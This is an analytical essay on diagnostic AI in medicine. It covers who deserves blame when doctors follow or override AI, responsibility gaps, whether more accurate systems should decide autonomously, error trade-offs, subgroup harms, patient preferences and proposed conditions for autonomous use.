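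A cautious doctor might order a test whenever she suspects disease or the AI flags it. Suppose each wrongly flags 10 of 100 healthy patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. She would then order tests for 19 of the 100. In the Swedish mammography trial, recalling every woman with the top risk score would have more than tripled the number of recalls.

Some doctors interviewed about AI in psychiatry for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* feared legal trouble if their assessment differed from the AI's. But the jury experiments did not measure what doctors do, so the size of any increase in testing is unknown.

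Legal pressure to follow the AI could sometimes improve diagnoses. The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight, and fear of a lawsuit might have made them give it more. But jurors who don't know the AI's error rate may penalise a doctor as much for dismissing a warning from inaccurate software as for dismissing one from accurate software. A doctor who wants to avoid blame would then follow the AI whether or not it was accurate.

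People often defend blame on the ground that it makes doctors careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a mild version of this idea on 96 doctors in China. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could then revise any diagnosis that differed from it. The four groups, each of 24 doctors, had different instructions about responsibility:

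| Instruction | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Making doctors fully responsible had no detectable effect on accuracy. Sharing responsibility equally may have reduced accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 21). Prompting a doctor to think again when she disagrees with the AI may therefore work better than a general warning that she will be blamed. But the groups were small, the doctors faced no real penalty, and doctors might ignore the reminders if they saw them every day.

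### Does the doctor deserve the blame?

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blaming someone for a harm. She must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known the relevant facts or been at fault for not knowing them. Moral blame differs from legal negligence, and a court can order someone to pay for a harm she could not have prevented.

The radiologist in Bernstein's brain-bleed case at least partly meets both conditions. She had the scan in front of her and could have looked again or asked a colleague. The AI's warning gave her information she would not otherwise have had, so it is reasonable to expect a better explanation from her than from a radiologist who had no warning.

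How much more blame she deserves depends on how often the warnings are false. In the earlier chest X-ray example, more than four in five of the flagged films were normal, so a radiologist who looked carefully at one and dismissed the flag would usually be right. Jurors see only a case in which she was wrong, and because they know the outcome, they can easily overestimate how convincing the warning was at the time.

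The two conditions are much harder to meet when a doctor has to approve an answer she cannot check. Suppose a ward doctor receives a sepsis warning that software calculated from hundreds of measurements, which she can accept or reject but cannot recalculate. The software is right for 90 of 100 patients. If she cannot tell which ten answers are wrong and rejects ten at random, she will on average reject nine right answers and one wrong one. So although she can change what happens to a patient, she cannot use that power to improve the result.

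The doctor also doesn't know whether this particular answer is wrong, only that about one in ten is. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, who has written about the burden AI places on doctors, says they often complain about this. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), he quotes a typical remark that the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, "and I don't know when or why."

Ignorance is a poor excuse if the doctor brought it on herself. If she skipped the training, failed to notice a missing laboratory result, or chose the software without asking for evidence that it worked, she is to blame for that earlier choice. In a hospital, however, managers usually choose the software and decide how many patients each doctor sees. If she had two minutes for a check that needs ten, much of the blame belongs to whoever set the schedule.

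### When nobody seems to be responsible

Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the idea that the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. If a machine learns from experience, its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame, and that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

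Much diagnostic software stops learning once its maker sells it, so his argument does not apply directly. But training has produced rules that nobody wrote, and the maker cannot predict which patients the software will misdiagnose. The maker can still estimate how many it will misdiagnose and decide whether that number is low enough to sell the product.

People tend to blame the doctor. *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* cites surveys in which most doctors and patients thought the doctor should be liable, although doctors were more willing than patients to hold software companies and healthcare organisations liable too. In one survey of radiologists, 41% wanted vendors to bear at least some responsibility for FDA-certified software.

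Removing the doctor seems to reduce blame rather than shift it to someone else. In a preprint by Choi and colleagues, summarised in UCSF's *CODEX Digest* (2026), 652 adults in the US and the UK read about a delayed diagnosis and assigned less responsibility when the AI had acted alone than when doctors were involved. If an autonomous system misses a patient's disease, fewer people may therefore think anyone owes her an explanation, even though her injury is the same.

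In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, a network of ethnographers, the person who takes the blame protects the system's reputation at their own expense.

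One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control when they suddenly had to fly by hand. Public accounts focused on their mistakes. Elish points out that years of flying with automation had given pilots little practice at taking over. Hospitals could put doctors in a similar position if they let AI make most diagnoses but still expect a doctor to catch the rare mistake.

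Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may be held legally liable for errors they had limited control over. This is most likely when an AI recommends a decision and a clinician formally makes it. The instructions for radiology software that Nash and colleagues describe have this effect, because they make the clinician responsible for every resulting decision.

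*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an ethics paper, gives two reasons why it matters who is liable, even though the hospital or an insurer usually pays. First, a lawsuit can hurt a doctor professionally and personally even if she pays nothing. Second, a software company that cannot be liable for wrong answers has no reason to improve its product beyond what it needs to make a profit. The second reason is somewhat exaggerated, because hospitals can stop buying bad software and manufacturers already face product liability. It is strongest where contracts pass the cost of claims to the hospital.

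The terms "crumple zone" and "liability sink" fit only some of the doctors who get the blame. They fit the ward doctor, who approved an answer she could not check, much better than the radiologist, who had plenty of control but dismissed a warning without looking at the scan again.

### Can anyone close the gap?

Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that complicated technology need not create a responsibility gap, because people decide how predictable a system must be before they use it and can agree on who will answer for it. For diagnostic AI, a manufacturer is responsible for testing its software on only one kind of scanner, and a hospital is responsible for ignoring a rising number of missed cancers, even if neither could have predicted an individual misdiagnosis.

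This reply works well when somebody was careless. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The Lancet*, adds that relying on a human in the loop places responsibility on individuals and hides the role of institutions. But sometimes the manufacturer tested the software properly, the hospital monitored it and the doctor had no reason to doubt it. If the software still misses a bleed, Johnson's argument shows who must answer questions about it, but neither the manufacturer, the hospital nor the doctor has done anything wrong.

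Someone could accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose this for military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. A senior person would agree to answer for whatever the robot does, in return for the authority and prestige of the post. Digital Diagnostics has similarly accepted liability for the diagnoses made by its eye-screening system.

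A promise can create a duty to pay, to explain and even to resign, but it is less clear that a promise can make someone deserve moral blame for an event she could not have foreseen. The promise also has to be voluntary. A doctor who must sign off the AI's reports to keep her job has not accepted responsibility in the way Champagne and Tonkens intend. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice agreed that "The LLM said so" could not justify a decision. One would consider sharing responsibility only if a manufacturer vouched for an answer and accepted legal responsibility for it.

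Another reply is that blame is only one kind of responsibility. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish it from three others: being able to explain a decision to the people it affects, answering to the public, and having a duty to prevent future harm. A hospital can take on these three even when nobody is to blame, by telling the patient what the software did, reviewing similar cases and paying for her care.

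This would meet much of what patients ask for. In the focus groups described in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted an identifiable person to be accountable, and one insisted that there had to be "a physician behind it." The doctors agreed that they remained responsible but pointed out that they do not control how the AI works. A doctor can be the one who explains a misdiagnosis and arranges treatment without being at fault for it. She will do this more willingly if an honest explanation is not used as evidence against her.

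Meaningful human control is an attempt to say when people have enough control over an automated system to be responsible for it. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

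That person can be someone other than the doctor at the bedside. For the sepsis software, it could be a senior clinician who knows its error rates, set its threshold and can switch it off. If the ward doctor cannot tell correct warnings from false ones, her signature adds no meaningful control. The main weakness of the two conditions is that they do not specify how much understanding is enough. A hospital could make them more precise by measuring how many of the AI's mistakes a reviewer corrects and how many new ones she introduces.

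### Disagreeing with a more reliable adviser

A doctor who can check the AI's answer still has to decide what to do when her own answer differs. Linda Zagzebski (2012), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that if an adviser is more likely to be right than you are, you should replace your own reasons with the adviser's view rather than weigh the two together. If you sometimes go back to your own reasons, you will be right less often than if you always defer. Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that someone who has set aside all her own reasons cannot recognise an absurd answer.

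In the head-scan case from the beginning, the software reports a bleed, but the radiologist sees only a streak of the kind that bone leaves on a CT image. Suppose that the software is right about 90% of such scans and the radiologist about 80%, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that half of these patients are bleeding. In 100 scans, only the software would be right in 18, and only the radiologist in 8. So if she knows nothing else, she should expect the software to be right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. Feeling sure should change that estimate only if her record shows that she is right more often when she feels sure.

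Now suppose she finds a scan from last year, which the software never received, and it shows the same streak in the same place. If she is five times as likely to find this when there is no bleed as when there is one, the odds, which were 18 to 8 in the software's favour, become 40 to 18 in hers. She now has a 69% chance of being right, although the software is still more accurate on average.

Zagzebski's advice therefore works best when the doctor and the AI have the same evidence. A doctor who has only looked at the same image again has little reason to prefer her own reading to the AI's, although her reading may still add accuracy when the two are combined statistically, as it did in Agarwal's study. She has a much better reason to override the software if she has information that it lacks, or if she knows that it is unreliable for this kind of case, as the Swiss programme found with images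 from one make of mammography machine. A general distrust of computers is not a good reason, even when it leads to the right answer.

A reasonable override will often turn out to be wrong. If the radiologist overrides the software in 100 cases like this one, about 31 of the patients will be bleeding. A jury that hears about one of those 31 cannot tell from the outcome alone whether her decision was sensible. It would also need to know what she knew, why she disagreed, and how often radiologists are right when they override for that reason. A hospital that records the reasons for overrides could supply that rate.

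She could still be careless in what she does next. A 31% chance of a bleed is far above the 10% at which further scanning was worthwhile in the earlier example. She can reasonably hold off on reversing the blood thinner while she orders a repeat scan and has a nurse watch the patient. If she sends the patient home instead, a jury could fairly blame her, even though she had good reason to think the software was wrong.

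The legal incentive can also favor the wrong decision when a doctor has good evidence against the AI. Tobia and colleagues consider a doctor who is extremely confident that the AI's standard advice would harm her patient. Following that advice would give her some protection in court, but they argue that a high enough probability of harm should outweigh this protection.

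## Should the more accurate system make the decision?

The more accurate system should probably make the decision for some narrow tasks, and diabetic eye screening comes close to meeting the conditions that would justify this. Emergency diagnosis does not, mainly because nobody has treated emergency patients on an AI's diagnosis alone and recorded the outcomes. Accuracy alone doesn't settle the question, because an AI can make fewer mistakes than a doctor and still do more harm.

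### The case for autonomous use

Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist, spent years dismissing predictions that AI would take over most of a doctor's work, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. He has since changed his mind. In the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) claim that LLMs already match or outperform licensed doctors at five tasks. The table gives some of their evidence, as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

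| Task | Result for AI | Result for doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information from the patient | AMIE drew out the complaint well in 97% of consultations with actors | 50% |
| Listing possible diagnoses | OpenAI's o3 put the right one first in 60% of 377 complex cases | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| Choosing tests | MAI-DxO was right about four times as often on 56 difficult cases | Tests cost more per case |
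| Prescribing treatment that follows guidelines | AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of consultations with actors | 37% |
| Managing chronic disease | Patients whose insulin a voice-based AI adjusted reached the best dose in a median of 15 days | More than 56 days |

Only the insulin trial involved treating real patients, and it had just 32 participants. The doctors compared with MAI-DxO were the ones without references.

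Emanuel and his co-authors also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having a doctor correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance." They rely partly on the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, where a doctor checking its work would be more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. In the essay, he and his co-authors predict that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors lose skill.

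This argument holds when a doctor has the final say on every case and cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. It is not an argument against audits or sending some patients straight to a doctor. It also describes an average, and the radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial may be an exception.

Medical Economics cites chess as a precedent. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. But unlike a chess program, which has the full position, a diagnostic AI has only the information that somebody has recorded or the patient has mentioned.

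Emanuel and colleagues predict that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows by 2030, and perhaps for many. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, and that LLMs can behave unpredictably when testers try to mislead them. They make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there, and they think the two work best together in that field.

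That exception is a problem for the forecast, because the diagnostic products that already work without a doctor, such as IDx-DR and ChestLink, mostly read images. The essay therefore predicts that autonomy will spread through tasks where there is much less experience with real patients. epocrates also notes that the essay dismisses a review of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models might well do better, but new studies have to show that.

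### Patients who have no doctor

The World Health Organization expects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. A patient who cannot see a health worker would get no diagnosis without the AI.

In this situation, even an AI that is less accurate than a doctor can help. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 people have a treatable disease, and its only doctor has time to examine 300 people. If she picks them at random and recognises 90% of the cases she sees, she finds 27 of the 100. If software with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90% tests everyone first, it flags 75 people with the disease and 90 without it. The doctor has time to examine all 165, and if she still recognises 90% of cases, she finds about 68.

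CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, uses a similar comparison. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the agency's November 2026 plan describes a "better than today" standard for medical AI, which takes into account the flaws in existing care. The plan is not binding and prioritises low-risk uses.

Rajiva Gupta, a hospital doctor near Delhi, sees the same opportunity in India but warns against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, he argues for automating low-risk administration first and giving AI more clinical tasks only after tests and audits on Indian patients. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class", with AI-aided doctors for those who can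 pay. Emanuel and colleagues reply that AI-only care may be the better of the two. If they are wrong, patients who cannot afford a doctor will suffer most.

People who use an AI without a clinician also have to describe their own symptoms, which can undo much of its accuracy. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios about someone who was ill. The LLMs identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the scenario directly. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people using their usual methods, such as a search engine. The models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may ask better questions, but developers still have to test their systems with the people who will use them.

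### The case for keeping doctors in charge

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine doctors, holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making." In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker and require physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that people with chest pain would not want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

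Some of the associations' claims are about safety, and trials should be able to show whether doctors' oversight prevents harm. According to TecnoAndroid, Whyte objects that many of the studies behind the JAMA essay were unblinded simulations. The cardiologist Eric Topol has called the essay's main claim unproven. The physician Ranji writes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine has often improved something measurable without improving patients' health. His example is the Nairobi trial, in which clinicians with an LLM wrote better records, but their patients had about as many treatment failures as the other clinicians' patients.

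These are good reasons to require trials before autonomous use, but they do not show that a doctor's review makes care safer, because the clinicians in Nairobi made the final decisions. The associations' safety claim is no better supported by evidence from real patients than Emanuel's is.

Other claims concern the doctor's professional role, and an AI's accuracy alone could not refute them. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology. Pierce reports that Philip Bernard of the Texas Medical Association fears that replacing a doctor's decisions with an AI's would break down the relationship between patients and physicians. *Beyond the Exam*, a paper on AI ethics, argues that some decisions must stay under human authority however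 capable AI becomes, because an AI cannot be accountable as a doctor can.

But a hospital can be held responsible for its software, and the person who comforts a frightened patient doesn't have to be the one who made the diagnosis. The oncologist Vinay Prasad suggests that some cancer patients might prefer an AI together with a kind local nurse who visits them at home. The need for human contact is therefore a better argument for keeping people involved in care than for giving physicians authority over decisions.

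Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Vinod Khosla, who wrote the JAMA essay with his son Neal and two others, has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI. Neal runs Curai. The AMA represents doctors, whose income and authority depend partly on what the law allows only them to do. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey of doctors by Sermo, an online physicians' network, in which 99% wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions independently. A survey of doctors' preferences can't show whether their patients would do better that way.

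The AMA's position is less absolute than its June policies suggest. It maintains billing codes for autonomous software, and Kallur reports that its October framework rests on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence." Under that principle, a system with enough evidence could earn authority that the June policies would deny it. AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes a firmer position, taken in November, that rules out licensing AI as physicians. That position would not prevent the FDA from authorising more devices like IDx-DR.

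### Giving AI and doctors separate work

Topol doubts that AI alone is better than doctors, but he also doubts that doctors should check everything it does. In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), he and Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, propose three ways for radiologists and AI to divide their work:

- The AI goes first, for example by gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
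- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- The hospital sorts the cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two work together on the rest.

Under the first two arrangements, a doctor still makes the diagnosis. The third includes autonomous use, so it needs the same evidence as any other autonomous system and a reliable way to sort the cases. Agarwal's calculation about chest X-rays suggests that dividing cases this way could work well, but the division has not been tested in that form. It would also change what doctors learn from, since a trainee who saw only the difficult scans would get little practice at recognising a normal one.

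Hospitals can also divide the work by setting limits in advance. UpDoc's software tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, but according to Hindustan Times, a clinician first sets the treatment target and the limits. Nobody has to approve each dose, and the software can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

Wachter accepts that doctors sometimes make an AI's results worse, but he warns against defining a job by its most visible task. According to TecnoAndroid, he compares doctors to doormen, whom people expected automatic doors to replace. Doormen also take in parcels and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Similarly, a doctor who no longer makes a particular diagnosis may still have to break bad news or help the patient choose a treatment.

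### Fewer mistakes can do more harm

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous disease. An AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and a doctor has 92% and 93%:

| | AI alone | Doctor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 20 | 8 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 27 | 63 |
| All mistakes | 47 | 71 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.3% | 92.9% |

The AI makes 24 fewer mistakes than the doctor, with 36 fewer false alarms but 12 more missed sick patients. If one miss does as much harm as *m* false alarms, the doctor does less harm when 12*m* is greater than 36, which means when *m* is above 3. Missing a bleed in the brain is clearly worse than ordering three unnecessary scans, but it is less clear whether missing a slow-growing skin cancer is worse than doing three unnecessary biopsies.

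The AI's maker could answer this objection by lowering the threshold. If the AI's sensitivity is above 92% when its specificity matches the doctor's 93%, it would be better than the doctor no matter how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

The figures in the table do not show whether that is possible. Statisticians often assume that the scores of sick and healthy patients form two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, lowering the threshold until the AI's specificity is 93% would raise its sensitivity to about 89%. It would then raise 63 false alarms, as many as the doctor, but miss about 11 sick patients, while she misses 8. The AI in this example is therefore worse than the doctor at telling sick patients from healthy ones. It makes fewer mistakes only because its threshold is high and most of the patients are healthy.

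A different AI could pass this test, so a hospital should ask for its sensitivity at several thresholds before comparing it with doctors. An LLM that names a single diagnosis is harder to assess this way because it has no threshold to adjust. A developer can instruct it to be more cautious, but would have to test how the instruction changes both kinds of mistake.

### Patients' values

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that this choice has no single correct answer. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes them as saying somebody "must answer" when good care departs from the textbook. They also expect clinicians to weigh the options differently from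 "a system with nothing to lose" because clinicians will have to answer for the result.

Their first point is strong, and it supports separating the diagnosis from the treatment. The second is less certain, because full responsibility did not make the doctors in Liu and Wu's experiment detectably more accurate. Those doctors, however, would never see the patient again.

An AI could also ask patients what matters to them, perhaps more patiently than a hurried doctor, but its developer would still influence the choice by deciding which options it offers and how it describes them. Rosalind McDougall (2019) raised this problem in *Computer knows best?*, using IBM's Watson for Oncology as her example. Software that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive puts survival ahead of other goals, and a patient who cares more about staying independent may not realise this.

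Diagnosis involves values too, though usually fewer. An 88-year-old who would refuse surgery may not want software to look for a slow-growing tumour. She can make that choice before the test, without a doctor checking the result.

### Answers without explanations

Many diagnostic systems produce answers without an explanation that a doctor could check. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that this should not rule them out. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have also harmed patients with treatments that had convincing explanations. He thinks hospitals should instead ask for good evidence that a system is accurate and useful.

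The AMA partly agrees. Its policy, described in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, is that explanations are no substitute for other evidence, such as randomised trials. But the AMA also wants independent bodies to judge whether an algorithm is explainable, and holds that a company's trade secrets do not override a patient's right to transparency.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia study that shows what London's critics worry about. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model with readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, some could have died. The most accurate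 model was a neural network with no readable rules. The researchers decided not to use it because it had probably learned the same pattern.

More testing on old records would not have exposed this fault, because the prediction matched the records. A trial with new patients could have exposed it, but only by putting asthmatic patients at risk. London's argument is therefore most convincing when researchers can first run a system without letting it affect care and check its results against a reliable reference standard. They can do this for an eye photograph, whose correct reading does not depend on how doctors treated the patient, but it is much harder for a prediction of who needs treatment.

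In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch object that doctors who do not understand a system's recommendation cannot give patients what they need to make an informed choice. But patients can often choose well if they know how likely the disease is, how often the system is wrong, and what each option would involve. Doctors cannot always explain their own judgements either, for example when a rash looks wrong to an experienced dermatologist. An explanation matters more when a patient wants to contest the result. An LLM will readily give one, but the reasons it states may not reflect how it reached its answer.

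### One fault in many hospitals

A faulty update can affect every hospital that uses the software, so it can harm many more patients than one careless doctor. Suppose that 200 hospitals each see five patients a year with a certain kind of bleed. Doctors miss 10% of these 1,000 bleeds, or 100 a year, and the software normally misses 5%, or 50. If an update makes the software miss half of them, it will miss about 42 a month instead of four.

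The software would still miss fewer bleeds than the doctors over the year if somebody corrected the fault within about 40 days. But a single hospital probably wouldn't notice in time, because each sees such a patient only about once every ten weeks. The manufacturer could test the update on stored scans, release it to a few hospitals first, and pool their results. Hospitals could also buy software from different companies, though the products may share faults if the companies trained them on similar data.

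Doctors in many hospitals can also make the same mistake, for instance when they all follow an outdated guideline. But software can change everywhere overnight, which also lets the manufacturer correct errors just as fast.

A system can also be better on average but worse for one group. Suppose that doctors find 85% of cases in every group. Software finds 92% in most patients but 72% in a group that makes up a tenth of them:

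| Who decides | Cases found among 900 sick patients in the majority | Cases found among 100 sick patients in the minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Software | 828 | 72 | 900 |
| Software for the majority, doctors for the minority | 828 | 85 | 913 |

Replacing the doctors entirely would find 50 more cases but miss 13 more in the minority. Sending the minority to doctors avoids that loss and finds the most cases overall. This is simple when the groups differ by scanner or age, but harder when they differ by ethnicity, because patients may object to a separate procedure and staff may not record ethnicity reliably. Doctors are also more accurate for some groups than others, so a fair test would compare them with the system in each group.

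### What patients want

Patients generally accept AI more readily when a person makes the final decision. Felix Busch and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 14,000 hospital patients in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. About 58% had a favourable view of AI in health care, but 73% wanted doctors to lead decisions, even if those decisions were slightly less accurate. About 70% preferred AI whose results could be explained. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes newer US polling in which more adults were open to health uses of AI if a human did a final review.

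Better accuracy alone may not overcome people's reluctance to rely on a computer. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress. They told everyone that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. Of those offered the assessment, 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor and 26% when it was a computer. Further experiments suggested that people expected a computer to overlook what was unusual about them.

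These preferences deserve respect, but they are weak evidence of how patients would choose between real services. Most people in the surveys had probably never received a diagnosis from software alone. When asked about "a doctor's final review", they may also have imagined a careful check rather than the two minutes a busy doctor might have. Views can change with experience, as they did among AMIE's patients in Boston.

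Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) argue in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* that patients should be able to refuse AI even when it is more accurate. Competent adults can already refuse medical treatment that would help them. But the right to refuse AI does patients little good if they have to wait six months to see a doctor. If many patients refuse AI, doctors also have less time for people the AI cannot help.

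European data protection law offers some support for such a right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, including explicit consent, but these are narrower for decisions that use health data. Article 22 could cover an autonomous diagnosis that determines whether a patient gets treatment, though it may not cover a result that only invites her to see a specialist.

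Consent is easiest for planned tests. Before an eye examination, a clinic can explain that software will read the photographs, how often the software is wrong, and how to see a specialist instead. An unconscious patient in an emergency department cannot make that choice.

### When would autonomous use be justified?

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose giving software authority for one task and one action at a time. Their scale has five levels, from giving information to adaptive management of a patient's care. The most important step is from the third level, where a person approves each action, to the fourth, where the software acts within set limits without approval. Before that step, they want a written "autonomy safety case" that links the software's authority to evidence from the place where it will work and lists the remaining risks. Hospitals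 would withdraw the authority if the conditions that justified it no longer held. Liu and Liu have not tested the scheme, and they stress that more autonomy is optional.

The arguments above suggest six conditions for such a case:

| Condition | Diabetic eye screening | Emergency diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leads to less harm than the care patients would otherwise get, including a doctor who uses AI | Probably, for patients who would otherwise miss the examination | Unknown |
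| The task is narrow and each result leads to an agreed next step | Yes | No |
| Somebody takes over the cases it cannot handle | Yes, staff repeat the test or refer the patient | Staff would have to recognise those cases quickly |
| A mistake can usually come to light before it does serious harm | Often, if the patient returns for screening | Often not |
| The hospital or manufacturer can detect a decline, including in one group | Yes, with pooled results | Difficult, because many of the diseases are rare |
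| Patients can choose a human, and somebody accepts responsibility for errors | Possible, and IDx-DR's maker accepts liability | Many patients cannot choose, and nobody has taken on the liability |

In eye screening, the best evidence for the first condition concerns how many patients get examined. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group was examined, compared with 22% of the referral group. Among patients whose AI result was abnormal, 64% saw a specialist. Software that misses some disease can therefore still find more of it than referral does, because more patients get examined.

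That reasoning is weaker for a patient who already sees an eye specialist every year. The specialist may also notice glaucoma, which IDx-DR does not screen for. Autonomous screening is safe only if patients come back, since the next examination is the main chance to find disease that the last one missed.

The AI's lead on past records is not enough to justify letting it make emergency diagnoses. Hindustan Times describes a newer system, MIRA, that worked through simulated electronic records by itself and diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for doctors. This task is closer to autonomous work than answering questions about a finished case, but no patient's treatment depended on it. A trial would have to count deaths, disability and unnecessary treatment, and compare the AI both with doctors alone and with doctors who use AI.

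Hospitals could start by letting the software take actions for which a mistake does little harm. For the woman who fell, it could order a repeat scan by itself whenever it suspects a bleed, because an unnecessary scan would do her little harm. The riskier decision to reverse her blood thinner should stay with a doctor until a trial shows that patients do better when the software makes it.
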